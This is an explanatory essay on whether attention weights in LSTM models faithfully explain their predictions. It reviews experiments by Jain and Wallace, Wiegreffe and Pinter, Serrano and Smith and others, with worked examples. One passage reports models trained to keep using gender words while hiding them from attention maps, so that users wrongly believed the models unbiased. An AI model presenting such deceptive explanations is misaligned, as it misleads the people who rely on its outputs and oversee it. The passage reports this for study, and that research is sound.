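# Attention weights and relevance propagation as explanations of LSTM sequence-to-sequence predictions

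## How LSTM models use attention, and what the weights are taken to explain

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence, the visits in a medical record or the hourly readings of a sensor. It processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Engineers often combine two LSTMs into an encoder-decoder, or sequence-to-sequence, model. The encoder turns an input sequence into a series of vectors, and the decoder uses those vectors to produce an output sequence, such as a translation or a forecast. Many such models also contain an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each input position for every output. The weights for each output are non-negative and sum to one.

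People who build or use these models often read the attention weights as an explanation. For example, if a temperature forecasting model puts 0.6 of its weight on the reading from 24 hours earlier, they may conclude that this reading drove the forecast. That conclusion can be badly wrong, and a plot of the weights doesn't show whether it is. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is another way to explain a prediction, and it doesn't need an attention mechanism. It is a backward pass that uses fixed rules to divide the value of the prediction among the inputs, layer by layer.

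### The LSTM cell

At each step $t$ an LSTM holds two vectors: a cell state $s_t$, which is the memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which the network passes on to other layers. Three gates control the memory. Qin, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, write the update for an input $x_t$ like this:

- $f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}; x_t] + b_f)$. The forget gate sets what fraction of each element of the old memory survives.
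- $i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}; x_t] + b_i)$. The input gate sets how much new material enters.
- $o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}; x_t] + b_o)$. The output gate sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state.
- $s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_s[h_{t-1}; x_t] + b_s)$. The new memory is the surviving old memory plus the admitted new material.
- $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t)$. The hidden state is a squashed copy of the memory, filtered by the output gate.

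Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The fourth line makes the memory a running sum. LSTMs are designed this way so that training signals can travel back through many steps, whereas in simpler recurrent networks they tend to die out. Every gate also depends on the previous hidden state, so an early input can affect a later step in two ways, by staying in the memory and by opening or closing the gates.

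### From a single vector to a context vector

The first encoder-decoder models typically passed the decoder one vector for the whole input, such as the encoder's last hidden state. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this was a bottleneck, because the vector has the same number of values for a fifty-word sentence as for a five-word one. They instead kept all the encoder's hidden states and computed a new summary of them for each output word. Their networks used a gated unit closely related to the LSTM. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, built the same kind of model from stacked LSTMs.

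The model calculates the summary in three steps. In what follows, $h_i$ is the encoder hidden state at input position $i$, and $d_{t-1}$ is the decoder's hidden state just before it produces output $t$.

$$e_{ti} = v^\top \tanh(W d_{t-1} + U h_i)$$

A small network, trained together with the rest of the model, computes an attention score, a single number, for each pair of decoder and encoder states.

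$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_j \exp(e_{tj})}$$

This is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights.

$$c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} h_i$$

This is the context vector, the weighted average of the encoder hidden states, and the decoder receives it when it produces output $t$.

Luong and colleagues also tried scores that take less computation, such as the plain dot product of the two states, and they used the decoder's current state where Bahdanau and colleagues used the previous one. In both versions, the weights are a softmax over the scores, which matters for interpreting them. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. They also always sum to one, so even an output that depends on nothing in the input has a complete set of weights over the input.

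Attention worked as a cure for the bottleneck. On 3,003 English sentences for translation into French, the model of Bahdanau and colleagues scored 26.75 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), while an encoder-decoder without attention scored 17.82. Both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Even an attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the model without attention, scoring 21.50. The model without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer. For example, near the end of a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, it translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into the French for "based on his state of health", while the attention model translated the phrase correctly.

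### How the weights became an explanation

Attention weights are easy to inspect, and Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as grids, with source words along one side and output words along the other. The grids resembled word alignments, the tables of which word translates which that older translation systems relied on. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", and the large weights followed the reversed order. "Zone" had its weight on "Area", and the next two French words had theirs on "Economic" and then "European". When "the man" was translated as "l'homme", the article "l'" had weight on both English words, which makes sense because its form depends on the noun after it. Bahdanau and colleagues described the grids as showing which source positions were more important for each output word.

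That description shifts from saying that one word corresponds to another to saying that one word is why the model produced the other. A correct alignment between words in two languages does not establish the model's reason for its output. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, illustrate the shift with a German sentence in which "verfügbar" has the largest weight when the model outputs "accessible". They write that it is tempting to take the weight as the reason for the output.

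In medicine the second meaning was the point from the start. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes in a patient's past visits, and they took the largest visit weights to identify the visits that contributed to the prediction. They had also noticed a problem with doing this in an ordinary attention model. There the weights fall on recurrent hidden states, and the recurrence mixes visits together. So they turned the design around. In RETAIN each visit's vector is a linear function of that visit's codes alone, and the recurrent networks serve only to compute the weights. A second set of weights, $\beta_j$, scales the elements of each visit vector. The contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ is then

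$$\omega = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]) \, x_{j,k}$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the vector for that code, $W$ is the output layer and $x_{j,k}$ is the input value. The attention weight $\alpha_j$ is one factor of several, and Choi and colleagues say outright that it shows which visit was influential but not why.

RETAIN performed about as well as an ordinary recurrent network, with an area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases above non-cases) of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706. For the paper's example patient, old skin complaints contributed little to the prediction and recent heart complaints contributed a lot. When the same visits were fed in reverse order, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. I think the contribution formula is a real improvement on plotting $\alpha$, but it holds both sets of weights fixed, even though recurrent networks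 compute those weights from the visits. A visit therefore gets no credit for changing the weight on another visit.

Qin and colleagues applied attention to forecasting a year later and kept the usual arrangement of weights over LSTM hidden states. Their model, DA-RNN, has two attention stages. The first weights the parallel input series at each step, such as the share prices of 81 companies when the target is the NASDAQ 100 index. The second, temporal attention, weights the encoder hidden states across time steps. Qin and colleagues define each of these temporal weights as the importance of one hidden state for the prediction, and they call the model easy to interpret.

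To test the first attention stage, Qin and colleagues added 81 noise series, made by shuffling the real ones, and found that the real series received larger weights. They tested the second stage, temporal attention, by measuring forecast accuracy. With 64 hidden units, the full model's root-mean-square error on the stock data was 0.31, compared with 0.41 for a version without temporal attention. Temporal attention therefore improved the forecasts, but they did not test whether its weights identify the time steps that a given forecast depended on.

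The use of attention weights as explanations has since spread widely. Vinayavekhin, Chaudhury and colleagues (2018), in *Focusing on What is Relevant*, presented a temporal attention layer as interpretable by construction, and preferred it to earlier ones partly because its plots looked more plausible. *Attention-Enhanced LSTM Modeling for Improved Temperature and Rainfall Forecasting in Bangladesh* (2025) treats the weights as showing which past periods most influence a forecast, and even as a source of insight into the climate. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) predicts how much longer a machine will last, and saves the weights over 30 operating cycles as heatmaps to show which cycles most influence the prediction.

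Papers often cite RETAIN as a precedent, even for models that lack its special design. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) cites it to support interpreting the weights of a Transformer, a network built from attention without recurrence, but adds that one row of weights does not describe the full prediction, because the output layer pools several states. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) dispute such interpretations altogether in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*. In a Transformer-based forecaster of electricity demand, they found that the most heavily weighted hour was a median of five hours from the day's actual peak, while the median error of the forecast peak was zero.

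### Faithful and plausible explanations

Reading attention weights as an explanation means assuming that, for a given output, an input with a larger weight influenced that output more than an input with a smaller one. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, pointed out that many authors had relied on this assumption and that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it. The assumption contains two claims, either of which can be false even if the other is true. The first is that a larger weight means a larger influence for the *hidden state* at that position. The second is that the hidden state at a position stands for the *input* at that position.

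An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's prediction depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) apply this distinction to attention in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*. They define attention weights as faithful if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction, and plausible if they give a justification that a human can understand.

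An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A large attention weight at 24 hours will convince anyone who knows that temperature follows a daily cycle, even if the forecaster actually relied on the last two readings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also use a hypothetical system to show that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlighting does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

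The worst case for Jacovi and Goldberg is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, because a judge who uses the estimate may act on reasons that the model never used. They argue that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, including when the method is attention. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input than demand perfection, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can therefore find a counterexample to any method.

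Researchers disagree about how much an explanation must show. Jain and Wallace found that quite different attention weights would often yield the same prediction, and argued that the original weights therefore cannot be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. A network's last layer can often produce the same output in several ways, but the trained attention mechanism still uses one in particular. This is a fair objection to requiring a unique explanation. It is less useful to someone who wants to know which past readings drove a forecast, because the model's use of these weights does not establish how much the weighted readings mattered.

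*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that, in general, inspecting weights cannot establish cause without an intervention. No intervention has become the agreed standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers must rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

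### What a weight leaves out

A small calculation shows how the first claim can fail. Take a model with three time steps whose output is a linear function of the context vector, $y = w \cdot c$. Since $c$ is a weighted sum, the output splits exactly into one term per step:

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i \, (w \cdot h_i)$$

We call $w \cdot h_i$ the readout score of step $i$. It is the output the model would give if that step received all the attention weight.

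| Step | Attention weight | Readout score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.47 |

The first step has 70% of the attention but the smallest effect on the output of the three. The second has less than a third of that attention, but its effect is more than eight times as large. The third lowers the output, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative. An attention weight sets how much of a hidden state enters the average, but the effect of that hidden state on the output also depends on the readout, which an attention heatmap omits. The RETAIN formula therefore multiplies the weight by the output layer and the input value.

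The second claim, that a hidden state represents its own input, conflicts with the LSTM equations. The memory at step 20 contains whatever the forget gates have let through from earlier steps. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of what entered the memory ten steps ago remains ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A large weight on the hidden state for 8 p.m. may therefore reflect a reading from 10 a.m. In a bidirectional encoder, which also processes the sequence backwards, the state can contain information from later inputs too. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that each of their encoder states carries information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby. This helps with translation, but it makes the weights a less precise guide to which inputs mattered, by an unknown amount.

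Information also reaches the output without passing through the current context vector. In the model of Bahdanau and colleagues, the next word depends on the context vector, the decoder's own state and the previous output word. The decoder's starting state comes from the encoder, so some source information enters the decoder without an attention weight. Luong and colleagues add another route, called input feeding, in which the vector that combines context and decoder state at one step becomes part of the input at the next. The current output then depends on earlier attention weights as well as current ones. The importance of this other information varies from word to word, and Moradi and colleagues observe that function words such as "the" depend more on the translation so far than content words do.

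In DA-RNN, the temporal attention weights explain less of the forecast than they first appear to. The decoder receives the past values of the target series directly, and those values have no temporal attention weight. For an index that moves minute by minute, its last few values are presumably among the best clues to the next one. The final forecast combines the last context vector with the decoder's state, which also depends on the earlier context vectors, each with its own set of weights. A plot of the last set can therefore be accurate and still omit the main reason for the forecast.

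### Occlusion and gradient × input

Researchers need another measure of importance to test attention weights against, and two are common. One is occlusion, also called leave-one-out, which removes an input, runs the model again and records the change in the prediction. The result depends partly on how the input is removed, such as by deleting a word, setting a reading to zero or replacing it with its average.

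Gradient × input multiplies an input by the derivative of the prediction with respect to that input. The product is a linear estimate of how much the prediction would fall if the input were set to zero, and one backward pass computes it for every input.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with a gradient score and an occlusion test. Their gradient score is the size of the derivative for the word that is present, which equals the size of gradient × input because they code a present word as 1. They held the attention weights fixed while computing this score, but they reran the model for the occlusion test, so the weights could change.

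That difference in procedure can change which step ranks first. In the three-step example, gradient × input on the hidden states, with the weights held fixed, gives the contributions in the table: 0.07, 0.60 and −0.20. If the first step is deleted and the softmax redistributes its weight, with the other two hidden states and their scores unchanged, the remaining weights become 0.67 and 0.33. The output rises from 0.47 to 1.33 because the large weight on a nearly neutral state had been diluting the other two. Deleting the second step instead lowers the output by 0.63, and deleting the third raises it by 0.27. By this measure the first step matters most, and the ranking matches that of the attention weights. Holding the weights fixed measures each step's share of the output the model computed, while deletion measures how the output would change without the step. An attention heatmap can therefore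 match one ranking and contradict the other.

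## Changing the attention weights in LSTM text classifiers

Jain and Wallace ran their tests mainly on text classifiers, which read one document and output one label. These models are simpler than encoder-decoder models because each document has a single set of attention weights, and the prediction depends on the document only through the context vector. Jain and Wallace expected attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction to agree with other measures of importance. They also expected the prediction to change when those weights were replaced with different ones (counterfactual attention weights).

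Their main model used a bidirectional LSTM as its encoder. An attention layer like that of Bahdanau and colleagues weights the encoder's hidden states, and a final layer turns the context vector into label probabilities. They trained the model on film reviews, tweets, news stories and hospital discharge notes, as well as on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained a model with no recurrence, called the averaging model. It passes each word's vector through one small layer, so the vector at each position depends only on the word there.

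### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

For each document, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half, as two unrelated rankings would.

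| Dataset and predicted class | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews), negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| AG News, world news | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
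| CNN news, question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With the LSTM, the agreement was mostly modest. For newsgroup posts about baseball, it was close to chance: τ was 0.08, which means agreement on 54% of word pairs. The agreement was much higher with the averaging model on the same data.

Part of this contrast follows from holding the attention weights fixed in the gradient score. The importance of word $t$ is then, up to a factor that all words in the document share,

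$$g_t = \left|\sum_i \alpha_i \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

where $\theta$ is the output layer. In the averaging model, word $t$ affects only its own vector. The sum then has a single term, which $\alpha_t$ multiplies directly, so a fairly high correlation is almost built in. In the LSTM, word $t$ can affect every hidden state, and its gradient therefore also includes the attention weights at other positions. The low correlations mainly count against the assumption that a hidden state stands for the word at its position. Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause.

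A long document contains many words that hardly matter, and their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary, which could lower τ even if attention picked out every important word. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but point out that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, typically by more than 0.2.

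Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided the problem of noise among unimportant words by looking only at the most influential word in each sentence. Their LSTM classified whether one party in a sentence helps or harms another, as in a claim that socialised medicine will hurt Medicare. They masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. On average, this word ranked between eighth and ninth by attention. The words ranked above it held more than 70% of the attention, compared with about 50% under a random ordering. The attention weights were therefore a worse guide to the most influential word than a random ordering would be.

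They then trained the attention layer on the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for each label, and the most influential word rose to about second place. On another collection of sentences, where the annotators had marked longer phrases, people found the trained weights more convincing than the untrained ones, but the weights remained unfaithful because the most influential word still came about seventeenth.

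Wiegreffe and Pinter find Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing and object mainly to the experiments with replaced weights. But Neely and colleagues, cited in the review *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), concluded that agreement between explanation methods should not be a criterion at all, because when they compared attention with several established methods, the methods agreed only slightly with one another. A low τ shows that at least one of two rankings is a poor guide to what the other measures, but it can't show which one is unfaithful.

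### Shuffling and replacing the weights

The experiments with replaced weights avoid this difficulty, because they need no second explanation to compare against. They need a measure of how far the prediction moves and a measure of how far the weights move. For predictions, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of label probabilities:

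$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y, \tilde y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat y_k - \tilde y_k|$$

With two labels, the total variation distance (TVD) is the absolute change in the probability of either label. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.80 to 0.79, the TVD is 0.01.

For attention weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

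$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \tilde\alpha_i \ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \tilde\alpha_i}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when no position has weight in both.

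They first randomly shuffled the learned weights among the words 100 times per document, keeping the hidden states fixed. In many documents the median change in the output was small, even where one word had originally held a large share of the attention. In one negative film review, for example, the learned weights highlighted the word "waste". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006. One likely cause is that the hidden states within a document are often very similar, so moving weight between them changes the output little.

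In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to find, for each document, the weights that differed most from the learned ones while changing the prediction by a TVD of at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many documents, it found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review, it found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and still give an output of 0.01. Jain and Wallace reject the original heatmap as an explanation because a heatmap of these weights would suggest a different reason for the same prediction. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when a single word had a large learned weight.

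The three-step model from the previous section also has alternative attention weights that give the same output. Its readout scores were 0.1, 3.0 and −2.0, and attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave an output of 0.47. Weights of 0, 0.494 and 0.506 also give 0.47. The first step's weight drops from 0.7 to 0, and the JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.35.

The clearest exception in their experiments was hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetic. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the learned ones. The researchers suggest that a few words in such notes are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops if attention moves away from them. Notes that the model labelled as not diabetic contain no equivalent words, and there the search easily found very different weights. An attention heatmap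 may thus be a reasonable guide to only one of a model's two classes.

### Whether a model could produce the replacement weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this procedure treats attention weights as independent of the rest of the model. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts the layer and the rest of the network together. The search also chose new weights for each document separately, without having to find a single attention layer that could produce them all. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their replacement weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer.

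This freedom makes alternative weights easy to find. An average IMDb review has 179 words and so 179 weights, while a two-label classifier outputs one number. The weights only have to sum to one and give roughly the right output, so Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised that the search succeeded.

They ran a stricter test by training complete adversarial models. Such a model $a$ learns to imitate the predictions of an ordinary model $b$ while keeping its attention weights away from those of $b$. For each document, the training loss is

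$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \ln\frac{\alpha_{a,i}}{\alpha_{b,i}}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. One set of parameters now has to work for all documents. The table gives some of their results, including F1, a measure of classification accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Dataset | Pressure to differ | JSD between weights | TVD between predictions | F1 |
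|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | none | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDb | moderate | 0.41 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDb | strong | 0.69 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | none | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | moderate | 0.41 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | strong | 0.65 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| SST | none | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.816 |
| SST | moderate | 0.51 | 0.036 | 0.823 |
| SST | strong | 0.62 | 0.039 | 0.819 |

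These adversaries produce less extreme weights than the document-by-document search did. On IMDb and Diabetes, weights that differ almost completely from the originals come with a noticeable change in the predictions. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate. They also concede that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

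The middle rows of the table support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On IMDb, raising the JSD from 0.04 to 0.41 increased the TVD by only 0.003 and did not lower F1. A JSD of 0.41 is a large difference, since the most heavily weighted step in the three-step example lost all its weight at a JSD of 0.35.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that trained adversaries are also limited as evidence, because changing the training objective produces a different model, whose attention may not tell us much about an ordinarily trained one. The adversaries do show that this kind of network *can* use words without its attention weights showing it. Bibal and colleagues describe how Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models still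 used those words, but the words no longer stood out in the attention map, and users wrongly believed that the models were unbiased.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary without an adversary, by training eight ordinary models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for hospital notes on patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that this variation makes the adversarial weights for those notes less remarkable. It also means that part of what a heatmap of such a note shows depends on the random starting values.

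The two papers disagree less about whether an explanation has to be unique than their titles suggest, and much of their disagreement is about what a heatmap is for. Jain and Wallace accept that the weights might give sufficient reasons for a prediction without giving all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that requiring uniqueness makes sense if an explanation has to identify which inputs were responsible.

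### Whether the classifier needs attention

A model's predictions might not depend on its attention weights because the task doesn't require them. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by training the same LSTM with every weight fixed at the same value, so that the context vector was a plain average of the hidden states. On IMDb, the F1 score was 0.879 with equal weights and 0.902 with learned weights. The difference was even smaller on AG News (0.960 and 0.964), 20 Newsgroups (0.934 and 0.942) and SST (0.822 and 0.831). Learned weights helped more on the hospital notes, raising F1 from 0.706 to 0.775 for diabetes and from 0.899 to 0.938 for distinguishing two types of anaemia.

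They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later tests. If equal weights work about as well, it isn't surprising that shuffled weights do too. The τ of 0.08, the most striking number in the correlation experiment, comes from 20 Newsgroups, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about models that need attention. This objection doesn't apply to the correlations of about 0.4 on the diabetes notes. A heatmap of a news classifier's attention weights is also still misleading, whatever the reason the model works without them.

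To test whether the learned weights contain any useful information, they used them in a simpler network. This network processes each word without access to the words around it, then averages the results using the weights it is given. The table shows its F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
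| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. On all four datasets, the simple network with the LSTM's learned weights outperformed the full LSTM with equal weights. It usually did badly with adversarial weights, although they worked on the anaemia notes, where they had stayed closer to the original weights. The learned weights are therefore not arbitrary, and the adversarial weights are not equally good substitutes.

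This is strong evidence that the weights mark words that matter for the task, but much weaker evidence about which words the LSTM's own prediction depended on, because a different network is using the weights. A doctor's list of words that suggest diabetes would probably help the simple network too, whether or not the LSTM's prediction depended on those words.

### Removing attended items until the label changes

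Jain and Wallace's test correlates attention weights with the influence of words. A low τ may therefore mean that the weights don't reflect which hidden states matter, or that the hidden states don't represent their words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only the first possibility. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the model's label changed. Their recurrent encoders used gated recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTMs, so the numerical results may not hold exactly for LSTMs.

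Some of the models were hierarchical, with a final attention layer over the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. In these models, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the label in only about 9 to 14% of documents. Removing that sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights were informative. But even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher than the random one's, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

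An unchanged label is by itself weak evidence against attention, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough for the right label. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the label changed. They compared different orders of removal, including by attention weight and by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the weight grew slightly.

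In the three-step example, this gradient is the readout score. Suppose the sign of the output determines the label. If we remove steps in the order given by the attention weights, we remove step 1 first, and the output rises from 0.47 to 1.33. It turns negative only after we also remove step 2. If we follow the gradient instead, we remove step 2 first, and the output falls to −0.16, so the label changes after one removal rather than two.

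The same thing often happened in the real models. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the label first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In 10 of these models, the gradient ranking was faster in more than half of all documents. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone. Finding a smaller set of decisive items is enough to show that attention missed it, and Serrano and Smith don't claim that either alternative is the best possible ranking.

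Removing weights is also an artificial change to a trained model, so part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here. But both rankings are tested with the same change, so it can't easily explain why one does better.

In models with one attention layer over all the words, the label often changed only after the removal had reached many words with tiny weights. A faithful explanation of such a prediction might have to list hundreds of words, too many to be useful. Labels changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which let each word's vector depend only on nearby words, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked items about as well as gradients did. Recurrent encoders seem to spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.

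### Weights without a sign

In the example, step 3 lowers the output, but its attention weight is positive like all the others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens with the most heavily weighted input. They removed that input and checked the model's confidence in its original label. If the confidence rose, they counted a violation, because the input shown in the heatmap as the main support for the prediction had worked against it.

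Raw attention weights had an average violation rate of 30.9% across the non-Transformer models, which included LSTMs and convolutional networks. Choosing an input at random gave 42.5%, so the weights were only a little better than chance. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight reduced the rate to 6.9%. In the three-step example, this product is each step's contribution.

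One example is a restaurant review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model labels negative. Raw attention can only mark both phrases as reasons for that label, although the praise counts against it.

Raw attention weights lack a sign, and they also often highlight the wrong input. On Yelp reviews, they had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying them by only the sign of the gradient reduced the rate to 16%, by only its size to 15%, and by both to 2%. The size of the gradient can't supply a sign, so it must help by changing which input ranks as most important.

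Some violations may have another cause. In the three-step example, deleting step 1 would count as a violation because the output rises, even though the step's own contribution was positive. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an input, which makes the result depend less on any one of them but doesn't remove this problem.

### Which claims hold up

Bibal and colleagues find that later papers supported both sides, often using different tasks and models. Madsen and colleagues later used the same bidirectional LSTM and eight of the same datasets as the original experiments, and added a newer Transformer model. They replaced the supposedly most important words with a placeholder, retrained the model and checked whether it was less accurate than after random replacements.

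A single round of this can fail to recognise a good explanation. If "great" is removed from "The movie is great. I really liked it", a new model can rely on "liked" instead. They therefore recomputed the importance scores after each round, before removing more words. Neither attention nor any of the three gradient methods they tried was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the task and the model. Their test has a weakness similar to the one they criticise in the trained adversaries, since a retrained model isn't the model whose prediction needed explaining. Still, their results are evidence against the general claim that gradients are faithful and attention is not.

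The title *Attention is not Explanation* is therefore too strong. Attention weights passed the replacement test on notes that the model labelled as diabetic, and they did much better in models without a recurrent encoder. The existence of other weights that give the same output also doesn't prove that the learned weights are meaningless. But Jain and Wallace are still right to warn that, with a recurrent encoder, a large weight on a word is not good evidence that the prediction depended on that word. Serrano and Smith's removal experiments support this warning without relying on Kendall's τ or a search for adversarial weights.

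Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that a test has to consider whether the model needs attention, how much the weights normally vary and whether a trained model could produce the alternative weights. They showed that learned weights contain information about the task. They did not show that the weights identify what a particular prediction depended on, and they don't claim to have settled the question. In a summary in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warn against a one-size-fits-all stance and recommend testing each task separately.

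Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained recurrent classifiers in a way that ties each hidden state more closely to its own word. Changing the attention weights then affected predictions more, and accuracy did not fall. Tutek and Šnajder still call the method "by no means foolproof", because a single bad explanation can do harm when people base decisions on it.

None of these experiments used a model that produces a sequence. Jain and Wallace left sequence-to-sequence tasks for future work, partly because they thought people care more about explanations in classification than in translation. In their review, Bibal and colleagues give a reason to expect different results for sequence-to-sequence tasks. They cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that attention over a single text acts much like a gate, but that changing the learned weights seriously degrades performance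 in tasks such as translation. Serrano and Smith's test would also need a new threshold, because a translation model chooses among thousands of words and almost any change might alter its choice.

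## Why shuffled attention often leaves an LSTM's prediction unchanged

Shuffling attention weights moves weight from some hidden states to others, which can change a prediction only if those states differ. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar an LSTM's hidden states are and argued that their similarity is one reason attention weights are often not faithful. They then trained LSTMs with more varied hidden states and repeated the tests. Their tasks included text classification and tasks with two inputs, such as answering a question about a passage.

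### Similar hidden states give similar context vectors

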